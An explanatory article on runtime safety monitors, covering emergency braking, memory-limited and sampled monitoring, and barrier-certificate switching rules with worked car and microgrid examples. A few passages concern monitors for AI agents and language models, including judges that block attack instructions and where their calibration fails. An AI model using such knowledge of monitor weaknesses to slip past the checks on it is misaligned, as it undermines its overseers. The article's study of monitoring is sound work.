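# How cheap a safety monitor can be while still staying sound

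## What a safety monitor does, and what makes it sound, cheap or conservative

A safety monitor observes a running system and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm, which hands control to something simpler or more cautious. Engineers add monitors to systems that they cannot prove safe beforehand, from fighter jets whose pilots may black out to language models that answer the public. A monitor has to judge only the current run, which *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) notes is easier than proving before deployment that every possible run is safe. But the monitor adds work to every decision, including the vast majority where nothing is wrong, so engineers need to know how much of that work they can cut before it starts to miss failures.

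Automatic emergency braking in cars is a familiar example of a safety monitor. The US federal standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines it as a system that detects an imminent collision and automatically controls the brakes to avoid or mitigate it. Most new light vehicles must have one from September 2029.

Suppose the system decides ten times a second whether to brake. Each time, it reads its sensors, estimates the distance and closing speed to whatever is ahead, and compares that distance with what the brakes would need. If there is room to spare, it passes the driver's inputs through unchanged, and otherwise it applies the brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the same loop for aircraft, spacecraft and robots. A primary controller, which may be a person, proposes an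 action, a monitor checks it against the current state, and a backup controller replaces or modifies it when necessary. Whatever takes over is called the fallback. In the car it is hard braking, but elsewhere it may be a simpler controller, a permitted action in place of a forbidden one, a weaker model, a refusal or a human reviewer.

A car at 80 km/h covers about 2.2 metres between decisions. If its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s², it needs about 31 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake for a stationary obstacle at any gap below about 33 metres, because if it waits until the next decision, the gap will be below 31 metres and the car will not stop in time. Slow computation raises that threshold by another 2.2 metres for every extra tenth of a second between reading the sensors and applying the brakes.

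An alarm helps only if it comes while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet, but no control input can prevent a crash. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A monitor must act before the system leaves the recoverable states, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

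The car also fixes the vocabulary:

- A *miss* is a failure, or an approach to one, on which the monitor raises no alarm in time. Braking at 20 metres counts as a miss if the aim was to avoid the crash, since the car still hits at about 47 km/h. The miss rate is the share of failures missed.
- A *false alarm* is an alarm where no failure would have followed, as when the car brakes for a shadow. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged.
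- A monitor is *sound* if it never misses the specified failure, provided the stated assumptions hold.
- It is *conservative* if it intervenes earlier or more often than preventing the failure requires. A brake that comes on at 60 metres is sound on a dry road and very conservative.

How early a safety monitor can intervene without being a nuisance depends partly on the people using it. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground, had to avoid interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery at the limit of their comfort. The results led to a design rule that a recovery doesn't count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

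### The always-alarm monitor

A safety monitor must do more than use few resources and miss no collisions. One that kept the brakes on permanently would do both, since it needs no sensors or computation, but the car could never move.

Versions of this monitor appear throughout the theory. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018), in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, call soundness "a relatively weak requirement" because such monitors satisfy it. In one of their examples, a server must answer each request before it accepts another. A monitor can enforce this rule by discarding every request on the ports it covers. That is sound, but it also disables a server that already obeyed the rule. They therefore add a second condition, transparency, which requires the monitor to leave a correct system's behaviour unchanged. Henzinger and Saraç give a similar numerical example, in which a monitor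 that always outputs zero provides a valid lower estimate of a server's longest response time but no useful information for the operator.

A monitor that blocks everything can also arise unintentionally. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied monitors that block dangerous actions by AI agents, and had 23 AI judges score 132 instructions, of which 35 were attacks. When Ray used a standard statistical method to set alarm thresholds that would keep the miss rate at 5 percent, the guarantee was valid but useless, because all 23 judges ended up blocking everything. Each calibration half held only 17 or 18 attacks, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5 percent miss rate without blocking everything.

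Designing a safety monitor involves three quantities: the resources it uses, the hazards it misses and the false alarms it raises. A claim about two of them means little without the third. A monitor that brakes permanently uses few resources and misses nothing, but it also brakes when there is no danger. A monitor that misses nothing and raises no false alarms may be too slow to act in time.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily the effect of false alarms can be overlooked. The study simulated a car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian, and added a simple monitor that checked image contrast and looked for detections that appeared suddenly. Measured frame by frame, the monitor performed well, catching about three quarters of the frames with a detection error and needlessly flagging only 6.5 percent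 of all frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80 percent. Part of that lost driving time came from a harsh rule in the simulation, where a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Even without that rule, a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent stops. At ten decisions a second, one false alarm per thousand decisions means a needless stop every minute or two.

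Whether false alarms or missed dangers matter more depends on the system. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. Lifts can tolerate many false alarms because a door that reopens for nobody is only a small annoyance, while failing to detect a person is dangerous. On the F-16, one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off, after which it would prevent no collisions. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

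Cars fall somewhere in between. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a four-year investigation of "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas. It counted about 25,900 incidents, in which cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour suddenly at highway speed with nothing ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows. It identified no crashes, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The braking came from cruise control and driver-assistance functions, which are separate from the emergency brake, but it is still a fair example of needless intervention.

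### Running cost and preparation cost

Running cost is the computation and memory the monitor uses, and the delay it adds, for each decision. Preparation cost is the computation, data and labour needed to build, verify or train it before deployment. The two can differ enormously. For example, checking whether a gap is below 33 metres takes one comparison, but establishing that 33 is the right number, and finding the right number for every other speed and load, takes engineers, test tracks and perhaps a proof. The car then stores the results as a formula or a table.

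Hobbs and colleagues divide monitors for physical systems into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit monitor checks whether the current state lies in a set of safe states that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit monitor simulates, at run time, what would happen if the fallback took over now. The explicit check takes little computation, but the advance analysis can become intractable for systems with many variables. The methods that do work often find a set much smaller than the true one, so the monitor intervenes too early. An implicit monitor avoids most of that analysis and adapts more easily when the system or its surroundings change. But it needs more computation at every step, and its forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they reach.

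Monitors commonly combine verification done in advance with calculation during operation. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) used a fallback for two drones that they had verified in advance only for a small region. To let the drones fly outside it, their monitor calculates at every step where the pair could end up under the fallback, including the effects of disturbances, and checks that they would return to the verified region. The calculation takes less than five milliseconds on a small onboard computer and allows flight that a simpler check would have refused. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a similar trade-off, in which the main controller has to demonstrate more in real time when the fallback is less developed.

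The work behind a learned monitor divides in the same way. Somebody has to collect labelled examples and train the classifier, but after that each decision may take very little computation. People who call a monitor "cheap" without qualification usually mean that it takes little computation to run, and they often leave out the preparation.

### Three grades of assurance

"It doesn't miss" can rest on a proof, a statistical bound or a record of tests, and each assumes something different.

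A proof starts from a model of the system. Damare and colleagues prove that their switching rule keeps a system safe forever, whatever the main controller does, provided that the system starts in a recoverable state and behaves as their equations describe. A proof for the car would assume that the brakes deliver 8 metres per second squared, the measured distance is right and the obstacle stands still. It would cover every case that meets these assumptions, however rare, and no others. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only half as much, the car needs 62 metres to stop, so if the monitor waits until 33 metres to brake, the car will hit the obstacle at about 55 km/h every time. The designer can restore soundness by always assuming a wet road, but then the car brakes roughly twice as early as necessary in dry weather. Much of the conservatism in proved monitors comes from such allowances.

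Proving a monitor sound also requires a formal definition of the hazard. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, observe that classical safety monitors work well when engineers can measure the relevant states and write the hazards down formally. Nobody can write a formula that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Ray makes the same distinction for AI agents: a program can check exactly whether payments have exceeded a cap, but a fallible judge has to decide whether an email contains personal information. In a camera-based brake, the proof may cover the braking rule, but the distance that rule relies on comes from a neural network with a measured error rate, so the whole brake is only as well assured as that network.

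A statistical guarantee needs no physical model. The designer collects calibration cases with known outcomes and sets the threshold (the score above which the monitor raises an alarm) so that an error rate stays below a chosen bound. This assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change the probabilities. The bound may cover only the less dangerous error. The robot monitor in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) has a bound on false alarms during successful runs but none on missed failures, and exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot takes on tasks absent from the calibration data. A monitor can also fail while its bound holds. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses monitors that keep adjusting their own threshold to hold the alarm rate at a target. They succeed even under adversarial changes in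 the data, but the same adjustment makes them miss a fault that grows slowly enough to look like harmless drift, such as a camera lens that clouds over across several months.

The third grade is a measured catch rate, the share of failures that the monitor caught in a test. Applying that rate to the road assumes that the road is like the test. The federal braking standard shows how specific test conditions are. The car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead, and it must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road. The pavement is dry, clean and high-friction, and there is no rain or fog. The system has to operate at speeds up to 145 km/h, but the tests in which the driver doesn't brake only go up to 80 km/h. A car that passes has missed nothing in those conditions, which is good evidence about similar conditions but weak evidence about a wet motorway at night.

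The grades do not rank the systems by safety. A monitor with a long test record in rain may well protect a driver better than one with a correct proof that covers only dry asphalt.

### Three families of monitor

Switching rules derived from barrier certificates apply to physical systems such as aircraft and power grids. The designer pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that has one sign for states proved safe under the verified controller and the opposite sign for all unsafe states. The monitor computes the function's current value, or estimates its value a moment ahead, and switches to the verified controller before the sign can change. Engineers can prove such a rule sound under a model of how the system's state changes.

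A shield is a monitor that computes, in each state, which of the available actions are safe enough, and blocks or replaces the others. The main controller still chooses what to do, but from fewer options. Shields are often used with controllers that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise try dangerous actions to learn their effects. Here too a proof is possible, relative to a model that usually has finitely many states, and "safe enough" may mean that the probability of failure is below a limit rather than that failure is impossible.

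Probes and other small classifiers monitor large language models, for which there are no equations of motion and no exact definition of a harmful answer. A probe reads the internal activations the language model has already computed, so it adds little computation. Other classifiers are separate models that read the text going in or coming out. Both kinds produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. There is no proof that these monitors are sound, so the case for them rests on measured or statistically bounded error rates.

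## How limited memory and skipped observations reduce a monitor's precision

A monitor can save memory by keeping only a summary of past events, save time by leaving some events unobserved, or do both. In each case it works with an estimate of the quantity that matters, and it can still be sound if that estimate never understates the danger.

Henzinger and Saraç built a general theory of such estimates. Their monitor reads a run of the system one event at a time. After each event, it outputs a number, called the verdict, that estimates a quantity defined over the whole run, such as a server's longest response time. The monitor bounds the quantity from below if its verdicts never settle above the true value, and from above if they never settle below it. (If the verdicts keep fluctuating, the definition uses the highest level they keep returning to for a bound from below, and the lowest for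 a bound from above.) One monitor that bounds a quantity from below is more precise than another if its estimate is at least as high on every run and higher on at least one. Some pairs can't be ranked because each monitor is closer to the true value than the other on some runs.

### Counting response times

A monitor needs two counters to track a server's longest response time exactly, one for the current wait and one for the record. It can add one to a counter, reset it or compare it with the other, but it cannot copy a value between them. So when the current wait equals the record, the monitor continues counting in the record's counter and resets the other. Suppose the first answer takes three steps and the next takes five. The record is 3 after the first answer. During the next wait, the other counter reaches 3, and the monitor then counts the remaining two steps in the record's counter,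 bringing it to 5.

Exact tracking takes four counters when two types of request can wait at the same time, and Henzinger and Saraç show that three are not enough. A monitor with three counters can store both records and use the third counter for the current wait, giving priority to type 1 when both types are waiting. Its record for type 2 may then be too low. For example, if a type 2 request waits 30 steps and a type 1 request is also waiting for the first ten, the monitor may record only 20. A monitor with two counters stores a single number as a lower bound for both records, and raises it only after seeing a long enough wait of each type, one after the other.

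A monitor can need less memory when some of the server's behavior is known in advance. For ten types of request, exact tracking normally takes 20 counters, but 11 are enough if the server never has more than one request waiting.

A real counter can also count only up to a limit set by the monitor's number of internal states, and each extra state raises that limit by one. Henzinger and Saraç construct a quantity that no finite number of counters can track exactly, although each added counter allows a more precise monitor. The monitor reads a stream of numbers in which 1 must always have appeared at least as often as 2, 2 at least as often as 3, and so on, and it has to report when this rule is first broken. Each of the infinitely many neighbouring pairs needs its own counter. An engineer can't use the theorem to work out how much precision the next counter would add, because "more precise"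 requires an improvement on only one run.

### Which way the estimate errs

The server monitors that ran short of counters all underestimated waits. That may be acceptable in a performance report, but a safety monitor that does the same will miss failures.

Suppose a fallback must take over if the server hasn't answered a request by the eighth step. An exact timer stores a number from 0 to 8 for each waiting request. A timer that uses less memory relies on a clock that ticks every four steps, and stores only the number of ticks since the request. Requests can arrive at any point between ticks, so the first tick comes one to four steps after the request, the second five to eight, and the third nine to twelve.

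A monitor that rounds up counts every tick as four full steps. It reaches eight at the second tick and raises the alarm up to three steps early, but never late. A monitor that rounds down leaves out the first interval, which may be incomplete, so it reaches eight only at the third tick and raises every alarm one to four steps late. Both use the same amount of memory, but only the monitor that rounds up is sound.

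Rounding up causes false alarms on answers that would have come just in time. If requests arrive at random relative to the ticks, half of the answers due at step seven come too late to prevent an alarm. A server that always answers within four steps never causes a false alarm, so the coarse timer loses no precision there.

A fixed deadline also limits how much memory the exact timer needs, because an alarm depends only on whether the wait has reached eight. Reporting the longest wait may require counting without limit.

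### What a finite observation can settle

Extra memory doesn't help with some properties, because no finite observation can settle them. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) uses three verdicts: true, false, and a question mark for runs that could still go either way. If the rule is that no error ever occurs, the verdict normally stays at the question mark while the run is free of errors, and the first error turns it permanently to false. This rule is a safety property, meaning that any run that violates it does so after finitely many events, and nothing later can repair the violation. Henzinger and Saraç recount that safety properties are exactly those for which a monitor can detect every violation.

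By contrast, a finite run can prove "the server eventually answers" true but never false, because the answer could still come at the next step. No finite run can prove "every request eventually gets an answer" true or false, because pending requests could still be answered and new ones could always follow. Designers avoid this problem by adding a deadline, since "every request gets an answer within eight steps" is a safety property.

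A safety monitor may detect a violation so late that it can count as a miss. Bollig describes a system in which an error is invisible when it happens and produces a visible change only after a stretch of normal-looking behaviour. The monitor eventually detects every such error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

Completed logs are easier to check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a detector for groups of language-model agents that share data. One anomaly it looks for is an agent reading the same record twice and getting different values because the record changed in between. The finished log shows whether that happened, which made it possible to give a machine-checked proof that the detector finds every such anomaly and reports nothing else. The proof does not cover whether an anomaly did any harm, which the study examined empirically.

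Sometimes a small tolerance is enough to make a property monitorable. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies weighted sums that smooth a noisy signal, such as a processor's temperature, so that sustained overheating raises an alarm but a brief spike does not. The sum for a given moment includes both earlier and later readings, with weights that shrink with distance in time. Suppose readings range from 0 to 1 and each later one counts half as much as the one before. After ten more readings, the remaining ones can shift the sum by less than 0.001, but the possible shift never reaches zero. If the sum is very close to the alarm threshold, the monitor still cannot determine which side it will end up on. The paper proves that no fixed waiting time is long enough for every run, and that exact, sound monitoring is impossible with finite memory.

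If the monitor is allowed to be wrong when a sum is within ε of the limit, it needs only finite waiting time and memory. A designer who cannot accept violations within that margin can tighten the limit by ε, which turns possible missed violations into false alarms, as rounding up did for the timer. The monitor can still need considerable memory because it must store the unfinished sums for several moments at once. In the worst case, a monitor that waits k steps for its verdicts needs at least k registers.

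### Skipping events

Processing every event takes time as well as memory. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) says that developers usually turn this kind of monitoring off in production code because it slows the program too much. Kalajdzic and colleagues (2013) point out a further problem in programs with real-time constraints, where the monitor's overhead changes the timing of the program it observes.

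A monitor can skip some events without losing any verdicts if it has a model of the system. Grigore and Kiefer use a Markov chain, which lists the system's states and the probabilities of moving between them, and assume that each event reveals the current state. Their monitor keeps skipping until one more skip could make it miss a verdict. Calculating that point requires the possible transitions, but not their exact probabilities. On 11 popular Java projects, the method cut the number of observations by about half on average. The monitor still reaches a verdict, with probability one, on every run that full observation would have decided. But the method puts no limit on how late that verdict comes, so a safety monitor would also need a limit on delay. If events do not reveal the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether a monitor can keep every verdict while holding its expected number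 of observations below a given limit.

In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues instead let the user set a target for overhead, the extra running time as a share of the program's normal running time. A controller switches monitoring on and off to stay within the target. One of their monitors recorded the smallest and largest value of each integer variable, which can reveal errors such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler made two copies of each function, one with monitoring code and one without. At every call, the controller compared the time spent on monitoring so far with the target and chose which copy to run.

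Monitoring every update more than doubled the running time of a file-compression program. With a 10 percent overhead target, the recorded ranges were typically at least 90 percent as wide as the true ones. The program updated one variable 2.5 billion times and others only once or twice. For the three variables with between 10 and 100 updates, accuracy was zero, because the updates came during busy periods when the controller had switched monitoring off. A version with a separate controller for each function was more accurate for rarely updated variables but less accurate for the busiest ones.

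These errors can also hide failures. A missed update can make a range too narrow but never too wide, so the monitor may miss an array index that went out of bounds once. If failures are rare and tend to happen when the system is busiest, a capped monitor may miss far more of them than you would expect from its average accuracy.

### Estimating what the gaps contained

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues use probabilities to fill the gaps left by skipped observations in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011). They first learn a hidden Markov model from complete logs. It describes states that the monitor cannot see, the chances of moving between them and the chances of each event in each state. While reading an incomplete log, the monitor keeps a probability for every combination of system state and progress towards breaking the rule. At a gap, it weights every event that could have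 occurred by its probability. In an illustrative model of a Mars rover, a dispatched command produces a reported outcome with probability 0.93, and that outcome is a success with probability 0.97. If the event after the dispatch is missing, the chance that it was a success is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.90.

They tested the method on 200 simulated rover logs, training on half of them. The rule was that every command must lead to a success report with no failure report in between, and about half the logs broke it. After removing 47 percent of the events, they grouped the logs by their predicted probability of obeying the rule. Within the groups, the prediction differed from the share of logs that obeyed the rule by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. These figures measure how well the probabilities match reality across a group, and the miss rate still depends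 on the probability at which the designer sets the alarm. The test also gave the monitor information it would usually lack, namely which command each missing event belonged to.

To stay sound, a monitor would have to treat every gap that could hide a failure as a failure. With nearly half the events missing, it would raise alarms almost constantly. A monitor that acts on the probabilities instead avoids these constant alarms, but its assurance is then statistical and depends on the learned model.

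Updating all these probabilities also takes computation at every event. Van der Maas and Junges (2025) move that work to before deployment by learning a finite-state monitor and verifying it against the hidden Markov model.

Statistical monitors can also report how uncertain they are. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a bank grants loans equally often to two groups. After each decision, their monitor takes less than a millisecond to output an interval and a confidence level, and the interval narrows as decisions accumulate. A pointwise guarantee of 99 percent means the interval has a 99 percent chance of being right at any one moment. For a uniform guarantee, the interval must have a 99 percent chance of being right at every moment of the run, which requires wider intervals. A monitor that could raise an alarm at any step needs a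 uniform guarantee for the 99 percent to cover the whole run.

### When skipping is safe

The harm from skipping observations depends on what the observed events imply about the skipped ones. Huang and colleagues also built a detector for stale memory, which a program has reserved but not touched for a long time. Once the program touches a block, the block cannot count as stale until a full threshold period has passed, so the detector can temporarily stop watching it. The detector makes no false reports because it reports a block only after watching it continuously for the whole period. It can miss an idle period slightly longer than the threshold, but not one longer than the threshold plus the longest pause in watching. Turning off monitoring for some functions would not work here, because a block could look idle while an unmonitored function was using it.

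For a quantity that changes gradually, a limit on its rate of change serves the same purpose. If a processor heats up by at most half a degree per step and the monitor reads its temperature every ten steps, the temperature can rise by at most five degrees between readings. To keep it below 90 degrees, the monitor must raise the alarm at any reading of 85 or more, assuming the fallback stops the rise at once. Taking half as many readings lowers that threshold to 80, which makes the monitor more conservative but keeps it sound. Barrier-certificate rules rely on similar bounds on change within one control period.

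Smoothing can tighten the bound. A lemma in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* implies that if the weights in a backward-looking average fall by a tenth per step, one reading can move the average by at most a tenth of the sensor's range. Many discrete events have no useful bound of this kind. For example, a program can delete a file in a single step, and a reading taken just before gives no warning.

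## Switching rules derived from barrier certificates

Like the processor's temperature alarm, switching rules rely on a limit on how fast a quantity can change, but they apply it to whole physical systems. The monitor reduces the system's state, which may have ten or more variables, to a single number. Once per control period (the fixed interval between decisions), it calculates the lowest value that number could reach by the next decision. If that value is zero or less, the fallback takes over.

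### Two controllers and a switch

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified main controller with a verified fallback. In each period, a switch either applies the main controller's proposed action or gives control to the fallback. The switch can return control to the main controller once the danger has passed.

The safety proof covers only the switch and the fallback controller, which can be simple. The main controller can therefore be a neural network with 200,000 parameters, and its owners can retrain it every night without redoing the proof.

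The switch has to act while the state is still recoverable, but the exact set of recoverable states is often too hard to compute. A barrier certificate defines a subset of these states and proves that every state in it is recoverable.

### What a barrier certificate proves

A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to every state. In its usual form it meets two conditions:

- h is negative in every unsafe state.
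- Wherever h is positive and the fallback is in control, h falls no faster than k × h per second, for some fixed positive number k.

The second condition means that h has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose k is 1 and h starts at 2. Even if h falls as fast as the condition allows, it is still 0.74 after one second, 0.27 after two and 0.01 after five. It gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. Since h is negative in every unsafe state, the system never enters one, so any state with h above zero is recoverable. (The general definition replaces k × h with any suitably smooth function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero.)

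Take a car that is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/10, so a natural certificate is

h = d − v²/10,

which is the distance that would be left in front of the car if the fallback braked now. It is negative for any position beyond the wall. While the fallback brakes, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the second condition holds.

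h can be negative before anything unsafe has happened. For example, it is −9 when the car is one metre from the wall at 10 m/s. Damare and colleagues, whose switching rule this section covers, give a stricter definition that requires h to be at least zero in every state outside the unsafe set. No function could meet that definition for the car, because h would have to be at least zero one metre from the wall and then drop below zero despite the braking. Their rule needs only the usual definition.

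The car's certificate covers every state from which the fallback can stop with room to spare. Most certificates leave out some states that the fallback could handle, which makes the monitor conservative but still sound.

### Predicting one period ahead

The switch has to establish that h will still be positive at the next decision, not just that it is positive now. This is because the main controller's action stays in force for a whole period, and the fallback can't step in until the period ends.

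In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues compute every state the system could reach within the period and compare them all with the certificate. Damare and colleagues instead predict the value of h directly, which takes far less computation because it only involves evaluating a formula.

The formula is a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates a quantity from its current value, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on. Write η for the length of a period and h′, h″ and so on for the successive time derivatives of h. The system's equations of motion give these derivatives for the current state and the proposed action. The prediction of order n is

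ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

Stopping after n terms leaves an error. By Taylor's theorem, the error has the form of the next term in the series, with the derivative evaluated at some unknown moment during the period. Engineers can bound it in advance by finding the largest value this term could take:

λ = the maximum of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| × ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!

This maximum might be infinite over all states, so they calculate it over a limited range for each variable, such as speeds between 0 and 30 m/s. The bound λ is then valid only while the system stays within those limits. To ensure this, they also calculate how far each variable could move in one period and shrink its range by that amount at each end.

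The monitor switches to the fallback if either of these is true:

- ĥ − λ is zero or less.
- The current state lies outside the shrunken limits.

At run time, the monitor only evaluates fixed formulas on the current state and the proposed action, does a subtraction, and makes a few comparisons.

### The braking car, step by step

Suppose the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, the period is 0.1 seconds, and the main controller outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². The stopping distance is 10 metres, so h is 2.

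At acceleration a, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/5), which here is −14 metres per second. The first-order prediction of h at the next decision is therefore 2 − 14 × 0.1 = 0.6. The second derivative of h is −a(1 + a/5) = −2.8 at any distance and speed, so λ is 2.8 × 0.1²/2 = 0.014. Subtracting λ from the prediction gives a lower bound of 0.586, which is above zero, so the main controller stays in charge.

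| Time | Distance | Speed | h | Prediction ĥ | ĥ − λ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 12.00 m | 10.0 m/s | 2.000 | 0.600 | 0.586 | no switch |
| 0.1 s | 10.99 m | 10.2 m/s | 0.586 | −0.842 | −0.856 | switch |

One period later h is exactly 0.586, because the second derivative is constant and the worst case actually occurs. The main controller proposes the same acceleration again, but this time the prediction is negative, so the fallback takes over and stops the car 0.586 metres short of the wall.

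If the monitor had waited another period, the car would have been 9.96 metres from the wall at 10.4 m/s. Nothing would have looked wrong, but the car would have needed 10.8 metres to stop, so it would have hit the wall at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

If the engineer doesn't work out the second derivative and uses a crude bound of 1 for λ, the rule is still sound because 1 is larger than the true error. But the first decision now gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the switch comes one period earlier and the car stops 2 metres short of the wall. A loose bound takes less work to derive but makes the monitor more conservative. The effect depends on the size of λ relative to the change in h over a period. Here h drops by 1.4 metres per period, so a bound of 0.014 is negligible, but a bound of 1 is about 70% of the drop.

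Slow computation makes the switch happen earlier, as it did for the emergency brake. If the calculation took a full period, the rule would have to cover the next 0.2 seconds. From the starting state, that gives 2 − 2.8 − 0.056 = −0.856, so the fallback would again have to take over immediately.

The limits on the state can also cause false alarms. Suppose the engineer calculates λ for speeds up to 30 m/s and distances from zero upwards. At 30 m/s the car covers 3 metres in a period. The method applies that worst case at every speed, so the rule would switch whenever the wall was within 3 metres, even if the car was slowly entering a parking space. The engineer can avoid this by lowering the distance limit to −3 metres, which the formula allows even though negative distances are physically impossible. In this example the wider limits don't change λ, because it is the same in every state. In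 other systems, they could make λ larger.

### Why the rule is sound

Suppose a period starts with h above zero and the rule leaves the main controller in charge.

1. The state stays within the limits for the whole period, because each variable starts further from its limit than it can move in that time.
2. The error bound λ is therefore valid, so h at the end of the period is at least ĥ − λ. This is positive, or the rule would have switched. The system ends the period in a recoverable state.
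3. In between, h stays positive too. With a first-order prediction, the lowest values h could take during the period trace a curve that bends downwards. If such a curve is above zero at both ends, it is above zero everywhere between them. So the system doesn't pass through an unsafe state on the way.
4. The next period also starts with h above zero, and the same argument applies again. Whenever the rule does switch, the fallback takes over in a recoverable state and keeps the system safe.

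A system that starts with h above zero therefore stays safe under this rule, whatever the main controller does.

The published proof does not fully cover the time between decisions. Damare and colleagues treat ĥ − λ, a bound for the end of the period, as a bound for every moment within it. Step 3 justifies this for first-order predictions. But they used fourth-order predictions in their experiments, and a fourth-order curve can dip below zero and come back up before the period ends. Such a dip is unlikely within a few milliseconds, but a complete proof would have to rule it out, for instance by bounding the lowest point of the predicted curve.

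The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are right, that the monitor receives the exact state, and that the fallback takes over without delay. It makes no such assumptions about the main controller. In the experiments, the neural network ran on a computer outside the simulator, and each exchange took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control period, so its actions arrived one period late. This delay can make the control worse, but the proof still holds because the switch checks each action against the current state, regardless of how the network computed it.

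### Tests on a microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated microgrid, a local power system that has its own generators and can run with or without the main grid. Solar panels fed the microgrid through an inverter, and the main component of the inverter's output voltage had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts to meet the safety requirement. The main controller was a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard device that corrects the voltage in proportion to an imbalance in power.

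The certificates were polynomials in the system's voltages and currents. Damare and colleagues needed 41 terms when solar panels were the only local source, 67 with a diesel generator added, and 92 with a battery as well. The switch ran as a small C program in a real-time simulator, so it had to keep up with the control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

A fourth-order prediction requires more arithmetic, because it uses four time derivatives of the polynomial, but its error is very small. With a period of 3.2 milliseconds, λ is the largest fifth derivative multiplied by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. That derivative may be large, since electrical quantities can change extremely fast, but the factor is small enough to compensate.

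To measure how conservative the rule was, they replaced the neural network controller with one that kept raising the voltage, and ran it 100 times from random starting voltages within 1 percent of the target. Without the rule, the voltage exceeded the upper limit of 494.4 volts after 130.2 periods on average. The rule switched after 127.4 periods, at an average of 492.1 volts, which was 2.8 periods, or about 9 milliseconds, before the violation. When a neural network certificate replaced the polynomial one, the rule switched after 128.1 periods, about 7 milliseconds before the violation.

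These gaps are measured from the switch to the violation, not to the last moment at which the fallback could have prevented it, so a long gap doesn't prove that a rule is too cautious. In the car example, the rule switches at 0.1 seconds, the last decision at which braking could work. Continued acceleration would cause the crash at about 1.08 seconds, almost ten periods later.

A short gap is more informative because it limits how early the switch could have been. The microgrid rule switched at most 2.8 periods early on average, and probably less, because the last recoverable moment cannot come after the violation. But the test covered only one kind of failure, a steady push in one direction while the microgrid was connected to the main grid. How closely a certificate fits the recoverable states can depend on the direction, so this limit may not hold for other failures.

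The rule raised no false alarms in ordinary operation. With the trained neural network in control, the monitor never switched in 100 ten-second runs, a total of more than 300,000 decisions. This was partly because training had heavily penalised the network for every action that would trigger the switch. A controller trained without the rule might trigger it more often.

The researchers also looked for starting states in which manipulated inputs would make the neural network fail. In the largest configuration, they found five among 100,000. All five led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor in place. Because the general claim rests on the proof, these cases mainly check that the program implements the rule correctly. They would be weak statistical evidence if the monitor were learned.

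### What a switch costs

The fallback is safe but slower than the neural network. From the same 100 starting states, the fallback took an average of 115.7 milliseconds to bring the voltage within one volt of the target, while the network took 84.3. After that, the voltage differed from the target by an average of 0.58 volts under the fallback and 0.17 under the network. An unnecessary switch therefore makes voltage control somewhat worse for a short time, which is less serious than a car braking on an empty motorway.

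How long the penalty lasts depends on when the monitor hands control back. Returning control too early could make the system switch back and forth between controllers. Damare and colleagues' monitor returns control when h would take at least m more periods to run out at its current rate of change and the state would take at least m periods to reach its limits. With m set to 2, 3 and 4, the fallback kept control for an average of 8, 13 and 18 periods respectively, or 26 to 58 milliseconds.

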